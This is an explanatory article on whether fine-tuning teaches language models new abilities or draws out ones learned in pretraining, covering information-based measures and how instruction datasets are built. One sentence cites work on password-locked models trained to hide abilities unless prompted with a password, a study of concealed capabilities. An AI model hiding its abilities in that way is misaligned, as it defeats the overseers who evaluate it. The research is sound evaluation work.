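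The researchers then replaced the training data with three rules that adjust Llama-2-7B's probabilities as it generates text. One makes ending the response steadily more likely as it gets longer, another penalises repeated words, and the third raises or lowers 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With these rules, the untuned model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after training on mathematics. The rules contain no facts or examples, so whatever the model knew about kickball when it explained the game came from pretraining.

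A win rate of 24% is far below 50%, and many of the answers were mediocre. The results show that a basic tendency to answer requests doesn't require varied or good examples, but answering well takes more.

### Reasoning from about a thousand examples

The experiments so far mostly tested chat. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small dataset could also produce a model that reasons at length. They collected 59,000 questions, many of them from competition mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its working for each. From these they chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, leaving out questions that two existing models could answer. They then tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 26 minutes on 16 processors.

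On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 8 correct to 15. It reached 17 with budget forcing, in which the program adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to end its reasoning. *LIMO* (2025) reported 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 examples. It proposed that so few examples are enough provided the model has been pretrained on the relevant mathematics and has room to write out long reasoning when it answers.

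*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the thousand-example result that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". Some details of s1 fit this conclusion well. Only 53.6% of the selected solutions were correct, so the model was probably learning how to work through problems more than it was learning the answers. Training on all 59,000 examples also improved results little further.

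Other details fit this explanation less well. Alibaba had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. The solutions it trained on came from a stronger model, which could have taught it new methods. The choice of the thousand examples also mattered. When the researchers picked examples at random, or only for length or variety, AIME scores were about 30 points lower on average. If the model had needed only a hint to think for longer, training on the longest solutions should have worked nearly as well. The test has only 30 problems, though, so each one changes the score by more than three points.

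Muennighoff and colleagues also had the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. It still did worse than s1. This shows that the original model didn't usually reach the right answer, but may have done so occasionally.

### A model's knowledge of its own limits

The distinction between having an ability and showing it also applies when models judge their own answers. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, compared the model's stated confidence with how evenly it spread its probability over the possible answers when answering the question. The two agreed better than chance before any tuning for the task. Agreement improved after instruction tuning and after LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and freezing the original weights.

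In a second task, the model chose whether to answer a question or hand it to someone else. Training on that choice also improved its stated confidence, although none of the training examples asked it to state a confidence level, so both tasks probably draw on the same internal signal. When the researchers altered the model's internal states along the relevant directions, its confidence reports changed but its accuracy mostly didn't, which further supports this explanation.

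In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, a few worked examples and asked it to predict the scores another model would give its answers. Agreement between the predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.70 on three benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement. A short programme of reinforcement learning and supervised training on 160 distinct examples raised this to between 0.61 and 0.75, so most of the final agreement existed before this training.

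*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) seems to contradict both. The correlation between its models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. But the researchers also changed how they measured confidence. Before training, they asked the models to state it in words, and afterwards they used a simple classifier to read it from the models' internal activity. The low first score may therefore mean only that the models were bad at putting their confidence into words.

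### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's evidence came from chat, where style counts for a lot. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, and scored them on standard benchmarks. Accuracy followed a power law:

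P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b). If b were 5, each doubling would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value.

They then sorted the wrong answers by type. After 100 examples, Llama-3 8B had nearly stopped making formatting mistakes. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, which was 7,500 examples for mathematics. On tasks like these, a model tuned on a handful of examples learns the right style but still gets many answers wrong.

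Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the LIMA version got 14.7% of questions right and the mathematics version got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA version on 84.4% of questions and the mathematics version on 0.24%. Because style can mislead a judge, the preference scores that supported the superficial alignment hypothesis could easily have missed a large gap in ability.

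A good part of the improvement Raghavendra and colleagues measured may have come from drawing out an ability the base model already had, rather than from teaching it to reason. An and colleagues gave untuned Llama-3.1-8B the same mathematics test with eight worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 55.7%. The comparison is rough because this model is slightly newer and the set-up was different.

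Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues trained an adjustment to this matrix alone in base Llama-2 models, using the token probabilities of Llama-2-chat as the target. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so training could only change how their output was converted into token scores.

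Changing the final matrix of the 7-billion-parameter base model cut its rate of harmful responses to harmful requests from 66% to zero, the same as Llama-2-chat's. In mathematics, the change raised the share of correct answers from 3.7% to 14.0%, closing about half the gap to Llama-2-chat's 23.0%. Across the two model sizes tested, it recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's improvement over the base model in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness.

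One problem is to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model added up the three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozens the customer bought. The altered model laid out the steps and multiplied correctly, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Llama-2-chat got the right total. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context, which a change to the model's last step can't supply. Those abilities need not be new, since tuning may have changed the earlier layers so that they made better use of something the base model had already learned.

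### Does "a few examples suffice" mean "nothing was learned"?

URIAL's short prompt and the three hand-written rules are better evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than the size of LIMA's dataset, because they can hold almost no new knowledge. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, so the dataset's size can't show that tuning taught nothing new. OpenAI's 2% figure can't show that either.

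Whether a thousand examples are enough also depends on the test. They were enough to satisfy LIMA's raters, but a thousand examples of the same kind left Llama-3 8B with a score of 14.7% on grade-school mathematics. The hypothesis is most convincing for tone, format and the habit of answering. It cannot be true of all knowledge, since Raghavendra and colleagues also taught models about news events that happened after their pretraining. Zhou and colleagues did say "almost entirely", which allows for such exceptions.

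A model that fails a task before tuning can still have learned something useful for it in pretraining. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B that the Allen Institute had saved during pretraining. On MNLI, an entailment test, later snapshots did no better than earlier ones before tuning, even with worked examples in the prompt. After tuning on 6,000 examples, the later snapshots did better, so pretraining had taught the model something useful that the prompts didn't bring out. On HellaSwag, which the base model had learned during pretraining, tuning didn't help at any stage.

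So tuning can depend on hidden preparation in the base model and still add something of its own. We can't separate these two contributions by counting training examples, which is why Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length as a finer measure.

### Which trial to run first

A developer who only needs a working model can leave that question open and try the cheapest method first. The developer needs to test each method on a fixed set of questions and score the answers for correctness wherever possible, so that wrong answers aren't missed because they are pleasantly written.

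The easiest way to test a base model is with a plain prompt that marks where the request ends and the answer begins. If the results are good, there may be no reason to tune. Poor results are only weak evidence that the model needs tuning, since Llama-2 7B scored 2.90 with this kind of prompt and 4.33 with URIAL.

The next thing to try is a few-shot prompt with about three examples written in exactly the style and format the developer wants. It is worth trying more than one set of examples, although Lin and colleagues found that using a different three made almost no difference with Mistral 7B. If the prompt works, the main reasons to tune are to save space in the prompt and to make the behaviour more consistent.

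A developer might start by tuning on 100 examples, then try 500 and 1,000. Sorting the remaining mistakes, as Raghavendra and colleagues did, shows what to collect next. If the format is still wrong, the examples may be inconsistent. If the format is right but the answers are wrong, the developer needs examples of the task itself, since adding general chat examples is unlikely to help.

The small tunes also help the developer predict whether a large one is worth doing. Suppose, for example, that accuracy is 30% with 500 examples and 33% with 1,000. If accuracy follows a power law, each doubling multiplies it by 1.1, so 8,000 examples should give about 44%, and reaching 60% would take roughly 77,000. A power law can't continue to 100%, and two points are a shaky basis for a forecast, but the estimate may be reason enough to look for a better base model instead.

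Any fine-tuning run can also make a model worse, so it makes sense to repeat the earlier tests after each one. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 59.8% when An and colleagues tuned it on the Alpaca dataset. After Chen and colleagues tuned Llama-2 7B on the LIMA dataset, its rate of harmful responses rose from 66% to 84%.

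## Measuring whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one

Suppose two models each solve 5% of a set of mathematics problems before tuning and 60% after it. One could already use the methods but tended to give a number without working through the steps, while the other learned the methods from the training examples. The scores alone don't distinguish the two. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid abilities on purpose by training models to show them only when the prompt contained a password.

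In the mathematics example, the first model only has to learn that it should use methods it already has, while the second has to learn the methods from the data. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how much information tuning adds, in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024.

The random part codes from the first section show the minimum information teaching requires. There are a billion nine-digit codes, so specifying one takes log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9 bits. A hundred codes take about 2,990 bits, and no training method can reliably teach a model all of them with less. A model that already contains the codes but prints them in the wrong format may need only a few bits to correct the format.

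### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information by the length of a computer program. They define a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of a task T at score d is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches that score on average:

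C(T at score d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }

If the program can also use a model's weights, which don't count towards its length, the result is the conditional complexity, C(T at score d | model). Subtracting this from the first quantity gives the amount of information the model contains about the task.

Without a language model, a program that solves grade-school word problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a model, a few lines of code and a prompt might be enough. A program that outputs the hundred part codes has to contain them, even if it can use a model, because the model has never seen them. A short program is therefore evidence of an ability in the model only if the task would need a long program without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that,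 for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones and reported the shortest they found. They counted the script and the data or weights stored with it, but not Python or its libraries. Some programs contained a compressed prompt with worked examples. Others contained compressed training examples and tuned the model on them before answering any questions. A third kind contained the finished weights of a LoRA adapter. The researchers used the model itself for compression, so text that it already predicted well took up very little space.

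They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, using checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. With no examples or tuning, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits by itself, so if this was a prompting program, the compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

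Prompts generally gave the shortest programs, while programs with training examples did better at medium lengths and adapters did best at the longest. The last improvements took far more bits than the first. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and about 25 million to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3's GSM8K score kept rising until the program was 6.2 gigabytes long.

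That last number is a poor measure of how much SmolLM3 learned, because 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the size of a file containing all of its three billion weights. A program that stored the compressed training data and repeated the tuning run should in principle be far shorter, since the largest dataset in the study compresses to about 30 million bits, under 4 megabytes. All of these lengths are upper bounds, and some may be very loose.

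For post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K, for example, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high performance possible and that post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach it.

We can't tell from this drop whether post-training revealed an ability or taught one. If a developer teaches a model a hundred part codes, a very short program can then retrieve them, because the weights now store the codes and the program no longer has to contain them. The post-training data for both model families also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect.

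The framework of Vergara-Browne and colleagues does help answer earlier objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis. One came from Raghavendra and colleagues, who showed that accuracy keeps rising with the number of tuning examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score, because the information needed for 72% may be small even if the information needed for 95% is enormous. A program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a typical image file, took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. The reply reconciles the two findings but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

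Chen and colleagues called knowledge superficial if changing the model's final matrix was enough to bring it out, and found that mathematics needed more than this. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, they got long programs and low scores. A short prompt did better because it could use the whole network. They see no reason to reserve the word "superficial" for knowledge that a final linear step can read. Chen and colleagues' result still shows that mathematics depends on changes earlier in the network, but it doesn't show that those changes contain much information.

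### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model absorbs during training. They explain the measure by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training procedure. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Alice encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer. She and the receiver then train their copies of the model on it, so the copies remain identical, and Alice encodes the second answer with the updated model. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, sending all n answers takes ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits.

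Not all of this cost reflects something the model has learned. Even the final model can't predict every answer perfectly, if only because people word answers differently. Its average loss L on new test examples measures what remains unpredictable to it, and n new answers would cost n × L bits. Subtracting this gives the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L

Suppose a model has losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 bits on four successive examples, and a final test loss of 0.4 bits per example. Sending the four answers takes 4.0 bits. Sending four new answers using the final model would take 1.6 bits, so the EDL is the difference, 2.4 bits. The first example contributes 1.6 of these bits, the second 0.6, the third 0.2 and the fourth none.

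If the developer adds four more examples, each with a loss of 0.4 bits, and the test loss stays the same, the EDL is still 2.4 bits, but the average per example falls from 0.6 to 0.3 bits. Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern in elicitation, where the first few examples show the model which ability to use and later ones add little.

When fine-tuning teaches an ability, the average EDL per example can rise before it falls. Suppose a factory has 100 parts with random codes. Each training example gives the code of a part picked at random, and the test questions are about the same 100 parts. Assume the model remembers a code after seeing it once and otherwise guesses. With 10 examples, the expected EDL is about 1.5 bits per example, because the model still fails on most test questions. It rises to 8.0 bits with 100 examples, then falls to 5.7 with 500, by which point nearly every new example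 repeats a known part. Donoway and colleagues describe the same rise and fall for tasks made up of several concepts, where a model can't do well until it has seen most of them.

### What a few simple cases show about EDL

Donoway and colleagues use several imaginary cases to show what EDL does and does not count. In one, the labels are random and the training labels have no connection with the test labels. If there are k equally likely labels, each takes log₂ k bits to encode, both during training and at test time, so the EDL is zero. This holds even if the model memorises every training label, because memorising them does not help it predict the test labels.

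The part codes would also give an EDL of about zero if the test covered only parts missing from the training list. The model would have learned a hundred new facts, but EDL measures only information that improves predictions on the test. It can detect newly taught facts only if the test includes them.

In a second case, a single yes-or-no answer accounts for all of the EDL. Suppose a model treats 1,024 rules as equally likely and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. If the correct answer is "yes", the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024, so sending it takes 10 bits. After that, only one rule is left. If this rule predicts every later answer, the test loss falls to zero and the EDL is 10 bits.

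Donoway and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. They say in their discussion that EDL captures the whole reduction in uncertainty about the rule, but their formal result caps one example's contribution at the entropy of its label, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. Both can be right if the cap applies to the average over many datasets. A surprising answer can take 10 bits to encode, but such answers are very rare when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

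For a real model, the competing rules may be different ways of reading a request. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". An example can show the model which kind of answer the user wants without teaching it any arithmetic.

The format of the answers can make teaching look like elicitation. If every reference answer begins with "The answer is", the model learns those words from the first few examples and its loss drops sharply. EDL per example may then fall before the model has begun to learn the task, and if the experiment stops there, the result looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer.

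EDL can also be small when a model has learned something important but rare. A rule that saves one bit on 2% of questions lowers the average test loss by only 0.02 bits. This matters if the ability is dangerous and the test set consists mostly of ordinary requests.

### Do real models show these patterns?

The best evidence comes from experiments that controlled what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching, in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

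*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring it to a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacks, to a comparable level, takes orders of magnitude more information.

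EDL depends on both what the model knew before fine-tuning and how the developer trains it. A different learning rate or order of examples can change EDL, so comparisons should keep the training procedure fixed. Training for too long can make it negative, because overfitting raises the final test loss. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning and say that applying it to reinforcement learning or preference tuning needs further work.

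### Counting trained parameters

A developer can also limit the information that tuning adds by limiting how many of the model's parameters it can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters and compared the results with those of the pretrained model and of a model in which every parameter could change. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fully tuned one 60%, a model that scores 40% has recovered half of the gap.

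Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and recovering 95% of it took between thousands and tens of thousands. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, described the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered well across tasks, model sizes and model families. These parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same with fewer.

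A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, enough for about 50 part codes. Such a small change seems unlikely to contain a general method for solving mathematics problems. If it greatly improves performance on new problems, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

However, the number of parameters is only a rough guide to the amount of information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained exactly 704 bits of information, and they measured how many fewer bits they needed to encode it with the trained model. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning stored about 4.

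The adapter's position in the network also affected how much it stored. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.0 bits per parameter, while those on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.1 bits per parameter.

Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network with random weights. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the network's output, most of these adapters stored slightly more information than those on a pretrained network. So pretraining doesn't increase how much an adapter can store. If a hundred parameters can do much more in a pretrained model, that must be because the model already contains something they can use.

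### The same ability can need different numbers of parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses a few trained numbers to control fixed patterns of change across the whole network. Training 13 of these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

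The model was the same in both cases, so its initial knowledge of mathematics can't explain the difference. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store details of the reference solutions, such as their wording, that don't matter for getting the answer right. If so, needing a million parameters to fit a set of solutions doesn't show that the model lacked the ability to solve the problems.

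Tan and colleagues' results support this explanation. They trained the same adapter with supervised training and with reinforcement learning until both versions did equally well at three-digit addition. The supervised version had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. They also hid two-digit secrets in the answers to some training examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in these secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a secret and so almost never received a reward for one.

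Part of the gain from training 13 parameters may be due to style or format. Alibaba had already tuned this model to follow instructions. In another set-up, Morris and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 88.2% before this training and 91.8% after it, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. They suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and only need to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

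Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. This may be because Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining, or because the architectures differ. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance.

### Comparing the measures

On school mathematics, all three approaches suggest that much of the improvement from tuning a capable pretrained model requires only kilobytes of information, or less. At Tan and colleagues' rates, 10,000 LoRA parameters could store between 2.5 and 4.3 kilobytes, while the program that raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2% was about half a kilobyte long. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and the parameter-count study didn't use LoRA.

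But a small amount of information doesn't always mean elicitation. A model can't know the hundred part codes without being taught them, yet they take only 2,990 bits, fewer than the 4,358-bit mathematics program. They would fit into between 900 and 1,500 LoRA parameters. The mathematics program is better evidence of an existing ability because it works on a wide range of new problems.

Running the same procedure on a model that lacks the ability makes the evidence stronger. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 1.1% on GSM8K from a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained version. Pretraining therefore supplied something essential, but the comparison can't show whether the model had already learned to solve the problems or had only learned the English and arithmetic that made the methods easy to teach. Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment is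 more precise because it changed one particular skill.

A large amount of information does not always mean teaching, either. The developer may have missed a shorter prompt, or the reference answers may be in an unfamiliar style. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. An adapter can store at least 2 bits per parameter when it memorises random text, so in elicitation it falls behind long before it is full. The researchers describe these thresholds as empirical and the theory behind them as an open question.

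All three measures leave out the work of finding the right change. Thirteen parameters take up only 26 bytes, but to find them Morris and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems three times over, with four attempts at each problem every time. A single training run therefore took about 90,000 attempted solutions, and they also tried several learning rates. Anyone who has the 26 bytes can apply them immediately, but finding them may take a good deal of data and computing power.

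Finding a short program or a tiny update that brings out a dangerous ability is strong evidence that anyone with the model's weights could bring it out easily. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety, because a better search might succeed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model's release would help someone with an unsafe task by comparing the task's complexity with and without the model. So far they can estimate only the complexity with the model, because estimating it without the model would require finding the shortest program that does the task from scratch.

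## Building the set of instructions and responses

Even if a base model needs only a few kilobytes of new information, a developer has to supply it as examples, each with a request and a response. The cheapest way to get both is to rewrite existing datasets using templates, as FLAN did. The answers are mostly reliable because people have already checked them, but the tasks are the ones researchers chose to study, and many have very short answers.

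Human-written demonstrations can be closer to what users want. OpenAI's contractors wrote them for InstructGPT, and volunteers later wrote public collections such as OpenAssistant and the multilingual Aya. Writing demonstrations is slow because the writers have to think of varied tasks and know how to do them.

Logged requests show what people ask chatbots for, but they can be very repetitive. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, to help build a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In one draft set of about 58,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, four characters from the visual novel *Doki Doki Literature Club* each appeared more than 900 times. The team kept at most ten prompts per character. The only replies in such logs come from earlier chatbots, so a developer usually needs new responses.

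A language model can write the instructions, the responses or both. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues kept human-written responses and generated the instructions. They took documents from the web, had a tuned model write an instruction that each document might answer, and used the same model to select the best pairs. On the Alpaca leaderboard, their LLaMA model after two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

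### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the base model GPT-3 write nearly all of its own training data. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Start a pool with 175 human-written tasks, each an instruction with one worked example.
2. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and have it write new ones.
3. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task.
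4. Have it write an input and then an output. For classification tasks, reverse the order, so that it chooses a label and then writes an input to match.
5. Discard any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. Also discard instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that repeat the input, and examples that give one input several different outputs.
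6. Add the remaining tasks to the pool and return to step 2.

Step 4 reverses the order because GPT-3 otherwise tended to write inputs that fit a single label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and 54% of the examples had no flaw in any part. Tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9, with no worked examples in the prompt. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8, and GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 of T0's examples scored 37.9.

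Such flawed data could work because GPT-3 had little to learn from its content. The model had generated the answers itself, so they couldn't add facts it lacked, and the only outside information came from the seed tasks, the prompts and the filters. Untuned GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so its score of 6.8 greatly understated what it could do. The 33-point gain from tuning looks like elicitation of abilities the model already had.

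Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 requests closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails, and rated the models' answers themselves. Ratings improved as the models were trained on more instructions but almost levelled off after 16,000. They then kept the training instructions and replaced the answers with ones from text-davinci-003, a later and stronger InstructGPT model. This improved results by 10%, so better answers still helped after adding more of GPT-3's own had almost stopped helping.

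### Alpaca and learning from a stronger model

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used text-davinci-003 from the start, generating 52,000 instructions and answers from the same 175 seed tasks for less than $500. Tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them took three hours and cost less than $100. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Five of the authors compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and its teacher's in 89.

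But this doesn't mean the two models were equally able. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. Its answers were short, like its teacher's, so it had clearly copied the style. The researchers limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003's outputs to develop competing models.

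The strongest available teacher model isn't always the best one. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students learned more from teachers that reasoned directly towards an answer than from teachers that explored many branches. It also describes experiments which found that weak students struggle with long solutions, and that shorter solutions or a smaller teacher can help.

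Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a way to choose a teacher that takes little compute. Each candidate teacher rephrases the same questions in at most 100 tokens, and the developer measures the untuned student's loss on the rephrased questions. When they tuned a student on 1,000 mathematics solutions from each teacher, the teachers whose rephrasings had lower loss produced better students. They suggest that the student learns more about solving the problem when the wording is already familiar.

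### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

If software can check an answer, a developer can sample several and keep the correct ones. This is often called rejection sampling. Suppose a teacher solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability of getting at least one correct answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the teacher solves a problem one time in ten, it has an 81% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. It can therefore supply solutions to many problems that it usually gets wrong.

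Rejection sampling also tilts the dataset towards easy problems. If the teacher attempts each problem 16 times, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 14 correct answers on average, while one it solves 10% of the time yields fewer than two. Keeping at most one or two answers per problem largely removes this imbalance, although the hardest problems may still drop out.

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite work in which selecting solutions whose steps were relevant and coherent improved results further. They also cite experiments in which student models benefited from solutions that contained errors, and s1 improved even though many solutions in its training set were wrong. But when the developer is trying to teach facts, wrong answers teach the model false information.

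### A worked case: Olmo 3's thinking data

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. The supervised dataset for its 7-billion-parameter version has 2,268,468 examples, and the team published all of them.

| Kind of example | Number | Share | Where the requests came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% | OpenThoughts3 and SYNTHETIC-2, two open reasoning datasets |
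| Programming | 669,354 | 30% | OpenThoughts3 and several collections of coding problems |
| Chat and precise instructions | 448,769 | 20% | WildChat, OpenAssistant and generated instructions |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4% | Aya |
| Safety | 89,642 | 4% | Prompts from Tülu 3 |
| Other | 5,271 | 0.2% | Table-processing tasks and questions about Olmo itself |

WildChat supplied fewer than 4% of the requests. More than 220,000 came from a method based on personas, in which a model reads a short description of an imaginary person and writes a request that person might make. These requests contain constraints that software can check, such as a word limit.

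The number of different requests is much smaller than the number of examples. OpenThoughts3 has 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and Olmo's team kept them all, so its 752,997 mathematics examples cover only about 47,000 problems.

Other models wrote the responses. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote many of those for mathematics, programming and precise instructions, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety. Some of the OpenThoughts3 solutions had been cut off at a limit of 16,000 tokens. The team had QwQ-32B write these again with a limit of 32,000, and dropped any that were still unfinished.

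QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 answers to each problem in one large programming set, and the team kept the answers that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Small programs checked whether responses to the precise instructions met every constraint.

The team then filtered the whole collection to remove examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, unfinished reasoning or too much repetition. It also removed responses that mentioned other AI developers, because a model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name as its own. A classifier sorted requests by topic so that the team could remove requests for images, which Olmo can't make, and keep fewer simple greetings. Ettinger and colleagues report that topic filtering improved the model's behaviour, but they judged this by trying out the model and give no score.

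### Choosing the proportions

To decide what to include, the team made a base mix of 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples. They added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time and trained a separate model on each combination. All the models started from an internal version of the older Olmo 2. The table below shows the average over nine tests and the scores on five of them. IFEval tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, AlpacaEval tests general chat, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

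| Training data | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
| + Aya | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| + persona-based instructions | 45.9 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
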